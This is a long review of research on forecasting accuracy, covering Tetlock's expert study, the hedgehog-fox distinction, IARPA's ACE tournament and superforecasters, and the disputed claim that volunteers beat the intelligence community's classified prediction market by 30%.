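Collins' review reports the defeats by extrapolation and regression. LeCompte, whose *Expert Political Judgment* summarises the book chapter by chapter, is slightly kinder about the simple rules and says that the average forecaster beat or tied some of them. (Simple rules also beat individual forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risks.)

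Much of the forecasters' error came from poor calibration. They gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and specialists did this more than dilettantes. Overall, specialists and dilettantes were about equally accurate, while the undergraduates did far worse than either.

### What the chimpanzee comparison means

In his introduction to an interview with Tetlock, Lehrer wrote that the pundits picked the right answer less than 33% of the time, so a dart-throwing chimp would have beaten the vast majority of them. Harford wrote that specialists were "barely more predictive" than chimps, which is much closer to the result for the average expert.

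In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), a follow-up to the book, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say that the original study did not show that experts are no better than chimps. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock described British politician Michael Gove's use of the book's message against experts who warned about Brexit as a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

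An expert who scores close to the chimp may still know something. For example, an expert might always give her favourite outcome 80% and the other two 10% each, and her favourite might happen half the time. She picks the right answer much more often than random guessing would, but she scores 0.06 when she is right and 1.46 when she is wrong. Her average is 0.76, which is worse than the chimp's 0.667. With the same knowledge and less confident forecasts (50%, 25% and 25%), she would average 0.625 and beat the chimp.

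A chimp that threw a dart and put all its probability on the outcome it hit would average a score of 1.33. The benchmark instead gives every outcome equal probability, and it is hard to beat partly because it is never overconfident. Someone without data or a model would still have got better forecasts from one of Tetlock's experts than from one of his undergraduates.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

Some experts consistently did better than others, and those who did well on short-range questions also tended to do well on long-range ones and outside their own fields. Thinking style distinguished the good forecasters from the bad, but years of experience and political ideology did not.

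Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, draw on several traditions and tolerate contradiction. He placed each expert on a continuum between the two. Foxes scored lower on "need for closure", a psychological measure of how strongly people prefer a settled answer to ambiguity.

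Foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, on both short-range and long-range questions, and both inside and outside their own fields. Regression models still beat even the most foxlike experts by a wide margin. Hedgehogs predicted too much change, and their boldest forecasts were wrong more often than right. They were especially weak on long-range questions in their own fields, perhaps because detailed knowledge gave them more material for defending a theory.

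Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds once the outcomes were known. He asked how likely an event was if the expert's own view of the world was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. Bayes' theorem then gives the amount by which her confidence should change. Suppose an expert is 70% confident in her theory, which gives an event an 80% chance, while the rival theory gives it 20%. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence should fall to

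(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%

After a failed forecast, foxes lowered their confidence in their theory by 59% of the prescribed amount, and hedgehogs by only 19%. In this example, where both start at 70% confidence, a fox would drop to about 50% and a hedgehog to 64%. After a success, confidence should rise to 90%. Hedgehogs made 80% of that adjustment and foxes 60%, which would take them to 86% and 82%. A hedgehog who is right half the time can therefore become steadily surer of her theory, because she makes most of the prescribed adjustment after a success but only about a fifth of it after a failure.

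Averaging forecasts removes most of the foxes' advantage over hedgehogs. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. By the crowd-error identity, hedgehogs must have disagreed with each other more than foxes did, so that their mistakes cancelled out. Someone choosing a single adviser has good reason to prefer a fox, but a panel of hedgehogs with different theories may do as well as a panel of foxes.

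Foxes overestimated the probabilities of detailed scenarios more than hedgehogs did. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them give probabilities to many detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 1. The sums averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes, who could imagine each scenario too easily. When the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

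### Excuses, objections and adjusted scores

Many experts disputed their scores, and hedgehogs relied on such defences more. Tetlock tested several of these complaints by changing the scoring and checking whether hedgehogs caught up with foxes:

| Complaint | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| My questions were harder | Credit for difficulty | Both groups gained, and the gap remained |
| You recorded the outcome wrongly | Allowance for disputed outcomes | Little help, as both groups disputed outcomes about equally often |
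| It nearly happened | Partial credit for near misses | The gap shrank, but only implausibly large credits closed it |
| It was safer to err on that side | Lighter penalties for the "right mistake" | The gap remained |
| I took risks with bold forecasts | Extra credit for correct forecasts of 0% or 100% | Hedgehogs' bold misses outweighed their bold hits |

The near-miss defence has some merit. If a forecaster gives a secession a 90% chance and it fails by a handful of votes, the usual short-form score is 0.81. Treating the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0 would lower the score to 0.36. But the experts were almost never as lenient with rivals whose forecasts had narrowly failed.

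These adjustments are a good reply to hedgehogs who thought the scoring favoured foxes, but they don't address the objection that the study was unfair to experts as a whole. The economist Bryan Caplan raised that objection on Econlib (2005), arguing that Tetlock's questions were a badly skewed sample. Tetlock chose hard questions and offered only plausible answers, which favours the chimp. As Collins points out, nobody could lose points by predicting GDP growth of a million per cent. An expert who averages 0.64 on hard questions would average 0.51 if a fifth of them were replaced with questions so easy that she scored a perfect zero, while the chimp would stay at 0.667.

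Caplan is right about the comparison with the chimp, and the results on these questions don't show that experts know little about their subjects. But the difficulty of the questions can't excuse the experts for doing worse than the extrapolation rule, which was tested on the same questions.

The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity, and the study had no public winners or losers. They probably gave many answers without much thought. Low effort could explain part of the gap between the experts and the regression models, and IARPA's later tournament, which produced the superforecasters, put much more effort into getting people to do their best. Low effort is less likely to explain why specialists failed to beat dilettantes, who worked under the same conditions. Some hedgehogs said they made forecasts to influence events or attract attention, but this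 motive was unrelated to accuracy.

The main reason for caution is that the dilettantes were highly educated professionals, many of whom presumably read the same newspapers as the specialists. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can make expertise look more or less valuable by choosing a weaker or stronger comparison group. The study shows that specialist knowledge added little to the accuracy of people who already knew a good deal about world affairs. It doesn't show that a random member of the public would have done as well, and the undergraduates' results suggest that they would not have.

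### Forecasts over 25 years

Some hedgehogs said that their theories would prove right in the end and that the questions closed too soon. Tetlock doubted this, because the hedgehogs' theories contradicted each other and only a few could be right. But he had collected a small set of longer-range forecasts, from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, which he and his colleagues were able to score in 2022.

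The questions were about things that change slowly. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the topic, which gave 15 experts on nuclear proliferation (4 in 1988 and 11 in 1997) and 9 on borders.

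The scores below are on the short Brier scale. The scores for people are averages of individual scores, so neither group gains from being larger. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because the researchers gave it the true frequency of change.

| Topic and horizon | Always say 0% | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
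| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Proliferation experts clearly beat non-experts at 10 and 25 years, mainly through better discrimination. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country went nuclear and 9% to the rest, against 52% and 13% for non-experts. Experts were also wrong less often when they put a country's chance above 50%, at 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts. The experts had no advantage on borders at any horizon.

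The evidence for the proliferation result is weaker than a p-value below 0.001 would normally indicate. The test used 126 comparisons, but these were 42 questions at three horizons each, and several countries appeared in both 1988 and 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The experts kept their lead when the researchers examined those three alone, and when they added Iran and other suspected countries, so it is less likely that the experts won merely by ruling out countries such as Sweden and Brazil.

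Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists find nuclear proliferation easier to forecast than border changes because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has no comparable account of why borders move. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two topics, so it is still a guess. The researchers chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a chance, so the results don't show that experts can predict elections or recessions 25 years ahead.

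The researchers also checked whether forecasts for different horizons were consistent with each other. If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. People's forecasts were closer to this formula than to adding up the risks, with average errors of 8 and 10 percentage points respectively. Tetlock and colleagues say that proliferation experts reasoned more coherently in this respect, but expertise did not significantly predict the error in their own regression (p = 0.31).

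In 1997, the participants also estimated the risk of nuclear war. Over ten years, proliferation experts put it at 5% on average, and non-experts at 13%. No war occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts, against 0.73 for the non-experts.

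## The IARPA experiments with volunteer forecasters

Tetlock's twenty-year study measured how well experts forecast when they had little reason to try hard. IARPA funded the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, which ran from 2011 to 2015, to find out how accurate forecasts could become if researchers did everything they could to improve them. Intelligence agencies use "contingent estimate" to mean a forecast that depends on a condition, such as how fast the eurozone will grow if a certain country defaults on its debt.

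*Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* (Matheny, 2010), a briefing for potential bidders, described the weaknesses of existing intelligence forecasts. Individual analysts or small groups made most of them, usually in words instead of numbers, and agencies rarely measured how far analysts disagreed. Published research had found that combining many independent forecasts improved accuracy, and that simple means and prediction markets were both hard to beat. A few studies suggested that giving better forecasters more weight would help, but nobody had tested this with detailed data on large numbers of people.

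### Five teams and a control group

IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page lists five lead contractors: three companies, George Mason University and the University of California, Berkeley. Tetlock, then at Berkeley, led the Good Judgment Project with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Each team recruited its own volunteers and chose its own methods, but all five answered the same questions, about 100 a year, and produced a new aggregate forecast every day. The teams could not pay their volunteers for accuracy.

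IARPA judged the teams against a control group. According to its call for bids, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), government evaluators would recruit a separate set of people and take the unweighted mean of their forecasts. The teams had to beat the control group's score by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. Intelligence analysts traded in a different group, the classified market known as the ICPM, so a team's margin over the control group does not show its margin over the ICPM.

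The Good Judgment Project reached the final year's target by the end of the first year, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, and IARPA eventually dropped the other four teams. Tetlock and colleagues report that the project beat the control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Kokotajlo quotes margins over the control group of 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

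It is not entirely clear what these percentages measure, because Tetlock and colleagues describe the control group as forecasters randomly assigned to work alone without training, whereas IARPA's call describes a separately recruited group. The margin would reflect only the project's methods if forecasters were randomly assigned, but it could also reflect differences between the people if the control group was recruited separately.

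The margin over the other teams has the same problem. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, reports that four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough volunteers, because forecasting took about an hour a week. The Good Judgment Project may have won partly because it had more volunteers, or more motivated ones.

Tetlock and colleagues estimated how much each part of their approach contributed:

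| Source of improvement | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | Other teams' forecasters | About 10% |
| Training | No training | About 10% |
| Teams and prediction markets | People working alone | About 10% |
| Better formulas for combining forecasts | Unweighted mean | 35% |

If each gain is a proportional cut in the Brier score, the four together reduce it by about 53% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.47), while the first three alone reduce it by only 27%. The calculation is rough because the gains have different baselines, but it suggests that statistics contributed at least as much as psychology to winning the tournament. But Eva Chen, who worked for a losing team before joining Good Judgment, told Popular Science that her old team had concentrated on algorithms and Good Judgment on people.

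### Training in probability

The project also ran randomised experiments on its own volunteers, which are much better evidence about what improves forecasting than its victory over the other teams. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The first year began with 2,246 people and covered 85 questions, and the second began with 1,648 people and covered 114. Dropout was 7% in the first year and 3% in the second. Participants received $150 or $250 a year regardless of their accuracy, and leaderboards gave them a reason to do well.

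In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each module took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change.

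Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. The table gives average Brier scores, on the original 0-to-2 scale, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of each question's life:

| Condition | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, working alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Year 1, alone but shown the crowd's forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Year 1, in a team | 0.33 | 0.30 |
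| Year 2, working alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Training lowered these scores by 8% to 13%. Participants chose which questions to answer, so the raw averages are not perfectly comparable, but the effect remained when Mellers and colleagues compared people on the same questions. The effect was less consistent at other times. For example, in the first week of questions in the second year, trained team members scored slightly worse than untrained ones (0.40 against 0.38).

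An effect of around 10% is impressive for a 45-minute lesson, especially since it lasted through a forecasting season of eight months or more. Kokotajlo reports that the benefit appeared in all four years. Trained people also revised their forecasts more often, so the lesson may have worked partly by making them take the task more seriously. Mellers and colleagues found that training still predicted accuracy after they controlled for when people forecast and how often they updated. But the untrained group had no alternative lesson of the same length, so other kinds of effort, such as thinking longer about each forecast, could still explain part of the benefit.

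A later version of the training provided some evidence about which part mattered. Forecasters could label their explanations with the principles they had used, and only one principle, comparing the event with similar past cases, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. But forecasters chose when to use it, and it may be easier to apply to predictable questions.

### Working in teams

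Psychologists had good reasons to expect teams to do better or worse than individuals. Team members can share information and correct each other's mistakes, but they can also talk each other into the same mistake, which averaging their forecasts can't remove. The project randomly assigned some people to online teams of up to 25 in the first year and 15 in the second. Members discussed the questions but entered their own forecasts.

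Team members' scores in the table are 17% to 22% lower than those of people who worked alone with the same training. People who worked alone but could see the distribution of the crowd's forecasts had scores in between, much closer to those of the other lone forecasters. Seeing other people's numbers therefore explains only a small part of the benefit of teams. Team members who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). Mellers and colleagues report in their 2019 overview that teams beat individuals in all four years.

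The project also taught team members how to question each other's reasoning and give constructive criticism, so the experiment tested teamwork and these lessons together. An office team without the lessons might do worse. The benefits of training and teams also overlapped in the second year, when untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else.

Kokotajlo quotes figures from the project in which teams were 23% more accurate than individuals on average, but only about 10% more accurate than the "wisdom of the crowd". One would expect this difference if teammates share information that averaging individual forecasts would have pooled anyway.

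Good methods could still produce a bad score. One question, from September 2011, was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered the figure as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the answer was Yes. Trained teams scored worse on the question (1.44) than untrained individuals (1.31). These scores are equivalent to constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The trained teams' forecasts may still have been reasonable, since events with a 15% chance should happen 15% of the time.

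### Prediction polls against prediction markets

The project randomly assigned other volunteers to prediction markets. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, team polls beat the market when a formula combined their forecasts, giving less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, then adjusting the result for over- or underconfidence. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time. Penn Today notes that the comparison left out the superforecasters.

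The market in that experiment was a continuous double auction, in which every buyer needs a seller. In the third year, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either this kind of market or one with an automated market maker. Over 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.245 for the auction and 0.211 for the automated market, which is 14% lower (p = 0.024). The auction did worst on questions with few traders. Traders may also be reluctant to tie up play money in contracts that won't pay out for months, which would explain why prices were least accurate early on.

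In the fourth year, the researchers compared the better kind of market with team polls, using both superforecasters and ordinary volunteers. These are the scores of the aggregate forecasts on 136 questions:

| System | Ordinary volunteers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team prediction poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

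The difference between polls and markets was not significant (p = 0.13) and may be partly due to calibration. Extremising the superforecasters' market prices, with the same setting that the project used for their polls, improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining traders' stated probabilities with market prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so an organisation with a market may benefit from also asking its traders for their probabilities.

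The choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of system. Superforecasters' aggregate scores were about 21% lower (lower is better) than those of ordinary volunteers, although the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. The plain average of the superforecasters' polls scored 0.166, beating the 0.203 that the sophisticated formula achieved with the ordinary teams. Atanasov and colleagues also tested ten pairs of superforecaster teams, each pair totalling 24 to 28 people, and every pair beat the full ordinary crowd of 430.

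This suggests that a crowd's accuracy depends on more than its size. The superforecaster crowds' whole advantage came from discrimination, and they were no better calibrated than the ordinary ones. But the project did not choose superforecasters at random, and it treated them differently after choosing them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they began as better forecasters or became better afterwards.

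### How the project chose superforecasters

At the end of the first year, the project took the five most accurate people from each of 12 experimental conditions, 60 in all, and put them in five elite teams. To qualify for this first selection, people had to have answered at least 45 questions. The project repeated the selection each year with roughly the top 2%.

Some experts whom Tetlock and colleagues consulted expected this to fail because of regression to the mean. A person can reach the top 2% through skill, luck or both, and the luck will not last. If luck alone determined the rankings, the top 2% in one year would be average in the next. If skill also matters, the advantage they can expect to keep is proportional to the correlation between one year's scores and the next.

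If scores follow a normal curve, the top 2% of forecasters are on average about 2.42 standard deviations better than the mean. Kokotajlo gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 across forecasters, so their expected lead the following year is 0.65 × 2.42 = 1.57 standard deviations. They would still be very good, but would lose about a third of their lead.

Mellers and colleagues found no sign of regression in the second year. Mellers et al. (2015) report the same result for two years in a row in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*. The superforecasters' averaged forecasts in the second year beat the targets IARPA set for the fourth year. Across the tournament, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead.

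The superforecasters' lead did not shrink after they were selected, which is strong evidence against pure luck. Lasting skill alone does not fully explain this, because the lead would then have been expected to shrink somewhat. Something that happened after selection probably made the superforecasters better.

Kokotajlo more cautiously reports some regression, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. With a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would be expected to finish in the top 2% again, so 70% would be remarkable. However, Atanasov and colleagues say that superforecasters kept the title unless they dropped out or asked to leave, so it is unclear whether the 70% figure describes their scores.

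Skill also persisted among people who never became superforecasters, though less strongly. Atanasov and colleagues found year-to-year correlations in rank of 0.38 for poll forecasters and 0.20 for market traders. Leaving out the best performers narrows the range of skill, which tends to lower these correlations. Market rankings are probably noisier because one large bet can determine a trader's earnings for the year. Even so, the top traders did as well as the top poll forecasters when the project put both in superforecaster teams.

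A later study by Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues, described in Popular Science, looked for superforecasters among 314 people over nine months and found two. The result is encouraging for organisations that can't recruit thousands of volunteers, but two people are too few to show much about how long such skill lasts.

### Selection, elite teams and effort

The 60 original superforecasters differed from other volunteers in at least three ways: they had done well before, they now worked with other strong forecasters, and they put in far more effort. In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of past performance from the other two by comparing people close to the cutoff. Those who just qualified and those who just missed had almost the same accuracy in the first year, and small amounts of luck decided who qualified. If the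 two groups then differed sharply in the second year, the invitation was the likely cause.

Horowitz and colleagues estimated that an invitation to an elite team improved accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035. Their estimate includes people who declined the invitation, so the benefit of joining was probably larger. Selection therefore can't explain all of the superforecasters' success.

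The 0.265 estimate combines the effects of everything superforecasters received with their invitation, including better teammates, a flattering title and guaranteed training. Some of the people who just missed the cutoff worked alone or had no training, so part of the estimate could come from training or from having any team at all.

The invitation also seems to have made people work much harder, or at least the people who accepted it did:

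| Second-year group | Questions answered per person | Forecasts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams | 61 | 1.6 |
| Superforecasters | 95 | 7.8 |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly 740 forecasts per superforecaster and 100 per ordinary team member. Frequent updating helps when scores are averaged across days, but ordinary volunteers often neglected it. When they forecast 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

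Superforecasters were clearly better even when a question was new, so updating doesn't explain all of their advantage. In the first week they scored 0.25, against 0.40 for trained members of ordinary teams (lower is better). By the last week the scores were 0.07 and 0.16. Their lead in percentage terms was largest at the end, when there had been more news to follow. Some of the early lead could come from effort, such as more research before the first forecast.

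Warren Hatch's experience shows how hard it is to separate effort from talent. Hatch, who worked in finance, noticed that some of his team's best members had disappeared, and later learned that the project had promoted them. He began explaining his forecasts in comments and revising them as news came in, as they had done. After a couple of months "it clicked", he told Popular Science, and the project invited him to become a superforecaster in the second year.

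### Is there a distinct forecasting skill?

Even if all of these results are correct, superforecasters may not have a special ability. They may just be intelligent, open-minded people who work hard at an unusual hobby. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others, which is compatible with this possibility.

The project's own data give the sceptic a good deal of support. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. The more accurate forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics. They also spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often. According to Kokotajlo, a statistical model that combined these traits and habits with training and teamwork correlated 0.64 with accuracy. That is almost the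 same as the 0.65 correlation between one year's accuracy and the next.

The model accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy (0.64 squared). The rest includes luck and possibly skills that the researchers didn't measure. The model also uses information about how people behaved during the tournament, so an employer couldn't get the same result by giving applicants an intelligence test. Tetlock has said that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts becoming a superforecaster about three times as powerfully as intelligence does, but Kokotajlo could not find the data behind this claim or an explanation of how Tetlock measured that commitment.

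The sceptical account is probably right about most of what made the superforecasters accurate. Their record is still real, and an organisation that wants accurate forecasts may not care whether it has found a distinct talent or a group of clever people who check the news every day. But the comparison with professionals becomes harder to interpret, because volunteers who forecast for fun can spend hours on a question that a busy specialist would answer in minutes.

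The volunteers were also far from a random sample of the public. Nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate education, and they knew more about politics than most people. Even among the volunteers, those with more political knowledge tended to forecast more accurately, so the results don't suggest that knowing about a subject is useless. None of these experiments compared the volunteers with a separate group of domain experts. A superforecaster who easily beats other volunteers on whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon might still be less accurate than someone who has studied its weapons programme for twenty years.

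## Volunteers against the intelligence community's classified prediction market

The famous claim that amateurs beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30% rests on a comparison with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), not on the Good Judgment Project's own experiments, which compared volunteers only with other volunteers. Staff with security clearances traded on this classified market while the volunteers answered many of the same questions for IARPA's tournament. The volunteers' best aggregate forecast was about a third more accurate than the market's prices. But the two sides combined their forecasts in very different ways, and when the volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the ICPM.

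### How the 30% claim spread

In his Washington Post column on November 1, 2013, David Ignatius reported that a participant in the project had told him the top forecasters "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" who had access to intercepts and other secret data. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, said in a comment on the review by technicalities and colleagues that someone had leaked the results to Ignatius and that the intelligence agencies never denied them. Tetlock discussed the claim in *Superforecasting* (2015), his book with Dan Gardner.

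Later accounts of the result named different winners and losers. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) cites a 2015 talk by Tetlock as the source for a margin over the classified market. A 2017 article by Mellers and colleagues said that superforecasters had beaten analysts, and Karvetski's *Superforecasters* (2021), a paper for Good Judgment Inc, added that the analysts had classified information.

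| Version | Winner | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatius, 2013 | "Top forecasters" | The average for analysts with secret data | About 30% |
| Tetlock, 2015, cited by Ciocca and colleagues | The Good Judgment Project | The classified prediction market | 25–30% |
| Mellers and colleagues, 2017 | Superforecasters | US intelligence analysts | Roughly 30% |
| Karvetski, 2021 | Superforecasters | US analysts with classified information | Over 30% |

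Mellers and colleagues cited a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, with Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten. Ignatius can't have relied on its final results, because its questions ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment Inc, point out that fewer than 20% of the questions had closed when his column appeared. They suggest he may have seen the previous season's results, but they don't know.

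The claims in the column and the study therefore seem to be separate, though their numbers are similar, and outsiders can check only the study's. Ignatius' wording is also ambiguous. If his source compared the best volunteers with the average analyst, the volunteers would have scored better even if the two groups were equally good.

### The released comparison

Goldstein and colleagues used the tournament's third season. Of its 161 questions, 139 also ran on the ICPM. They compared the ICPM's prices with the volunteers' own prediction market and with about twenty formulas for combining the volunteers' polls. technicalities and colleagues summarise the results:

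| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| ICPM | 0.23 |
| Volunteers' own prediction market | About the same as the ICPM |
| Plain average of volunteers' forecasts | Notably worse than the ICPM |
| Best formula for volunteers' polls ("All Surveys Logit") | 0.15 |

The famous gap is the difference between the first and last rows:

(0.23 − 0.15) / 0.23 = 34.8%

The published figure is 34.7%, presumably because Goldstein and colleagues calculated it before rounding the scores. On IARPA's 0-to-2 scale, a forecaster who always gave 66% to the outcome that happened would score 0.23, and one who always gave it 73% would score 0.15.

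The gap is 0.04 on the short scale, which is probably too large to be luck. If the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 20 percentage points, MacKay's upper limit for the standard deviation of the gap is 0.2/√139, or 0.017, less than half the gap. The evidence would be weaker if many of the questions depended on the same events.

Other scores from that season also suggest that the volunteers' market did about as well as the ICPM. The project's two experimental markets scored 0.245 and 0.211 on 147 questions, and the ICPM's 0.23 lies between them. The two sets of questions were not identical, but if both came from the season's 161, they shared at least 125.

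### How All Surveys Logit worked

"Surveys" was the project's name for its prediction polls. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for a probability of 50%, positive above that and negative below it. The method had three steps:

1. Take the most recent forecasts from a selection of the people in the polls.
2. Give each person a weight that depends on their past accuracy, their expertise and their results on psychological tests.
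3. Combine the weighted forecasts and extremise the result, by an amount the project had optimised.

Suppose four volunteers forecast whether a ceasefire will last until June. One of them hasn't updated for two months, so the method ignores him. These numbers and weights are invented:

| Volunteer | Forecast | Log-odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of date | 30% | Not used | 0 |
| Average record | 60% | 0.41 | 0.2 |
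| Good record | 70% | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Excellent record | 85% | 1.73 | 0.5 |

The weighted average of the log-odds is 1.20, or a probability of 77%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 gives 1.80, or 86%, which is the same as putting 77% into the extremising formula with a = 1.5. The plain average of all four forecasts is only 61%.

If the ceasefire lasts, the weighted and extremised forecast scores 0.04 and the plain average scores 0.30. If it collapses, they score 1.47 and 0.75 respectively. The method therefore depends on past accuracy predicting future accuracy, which the project's experiments suggest it did.

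Tim Oliver, who checked the project's public data, says the pool contained thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Because past accuracy affected the weights, the superforecasters probably had influence far out of proportion to their numbers.

### Where the gap could come from

The choice of formula made a bigger difference than the choice between volunteers and intelligence staff. The volunteers' plain average scored worse than 0.23, while the best formula scored 0.15, a reduction of more than 35% and in line with the project's usual gain. If Goldstein and colleagues had tested only the plain average, they would have found that the intelligence staff forecast better than the volunteers.

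The poll also had an advantage over the market, but its size is uncertain. In their review, technicalities and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the ICPM's apparently low trading volume. The ICPM used an automated market maker, but its prices still changed only when somebody traded. Misha Yagudin, who co-wrote the review, thinks that intelligence staff would have closed much of the gap if they had used a poll with the same formula, though nobody has tested this.

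Results from the project's fourth season suggest that switching from a market to a poll would not have been enough by itself. Ordinary volunteers' scores were only 6% lower in team polls than in a market, while replacing them with superforecasters in the same kind of poll lowered scores by another 23%. All Surveys Logit may have done so well mainly because it could find the best forecasters and give them more weight.

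The volunteers whose market tied with the ICPM were probably not the project's best, because in the third season superforecasters took part in the polls and the project had no market for them. But the intelligence agencies had not picked out their best forecasters either. Some of their thousands of cleared staff could probably have become superforecasters, and a poll might have found them.

Choosing the formula after seeing the results matters less, because a runner-up 2% worse than the winner would still score 0.153, which is 33% better than the ICPM.

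The daily average's flaw on questions that can close early may have helped the volunteers a little, because it affected incentives in the polls but not in the ICPM.

The two groups also differed in motivation. Oliver asks whether the $150 in gift cards that volunteers received for a year's work could explain the whole gap. That seems unlikely, since the payment didn't depend on accuracy. Effort is a more plausible explanation. The ICPM's 4,300 users made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, or about 44 each, while a typical superforecaster made roughly 740 in a single season.

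Secret information may have made the traders less accurate. Experiments have found a "secrecy heuristic", in which people give information more weight because it is secret. One official told Ciocca and colleagues that people "have been conditioned to think that classified info is gospel". If ICPM traders overrated a doubtful secret report, they could have been less accurate than someone who had read only the news. Goldstein and colleagues raised this as a possible explanation, along with payment and the choice of formula, but no one can tell from the scores how much each contributed.

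The study still supports the conclusion that, on these questions, the government could have got better forecasts from a well-run poll of outsiders than from its classified market. It provides much weaker evidence that the outsiders were better forecasters, and the tie between the two markets is some evidence that ordinary volunteers were not.

Even a tie would be impressive for people without security clearances if the secret reports were useful. But much of the information about the ICPM is still classified, so outsiders can't tell how often its traders had secret reports relevant to a question.

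### The correction of 2022

In a review published by the consultancy Arb Research in March 2022, technicalities and colleagues argued that the 30% claim was misleading. But they originally repeated part of the mistake by describing Goldstein's study as a victory for superforecasters. Oliver objected in the comments that the winning formula had also used the forecasts of thousands of ordinary volunteers.

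Yagudin first defended the description by quoting the 2017 article by Mellers and colleagues, which said that superforecasters had outperformed analysts. He argued that the project's leaders were the best authority on their own methods. He also thought that a formula giving more weight to accurate forecasters would be at least as good as a group of superforecasters. That may be true, but it does not show that superforecasters took part in a direct comparison.

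Arb then asked Good Judgment Inc, which confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. The reviewers changed "superforecasters" to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method" and wrote that they knew of no research comparing superforecasters with the ICPM.

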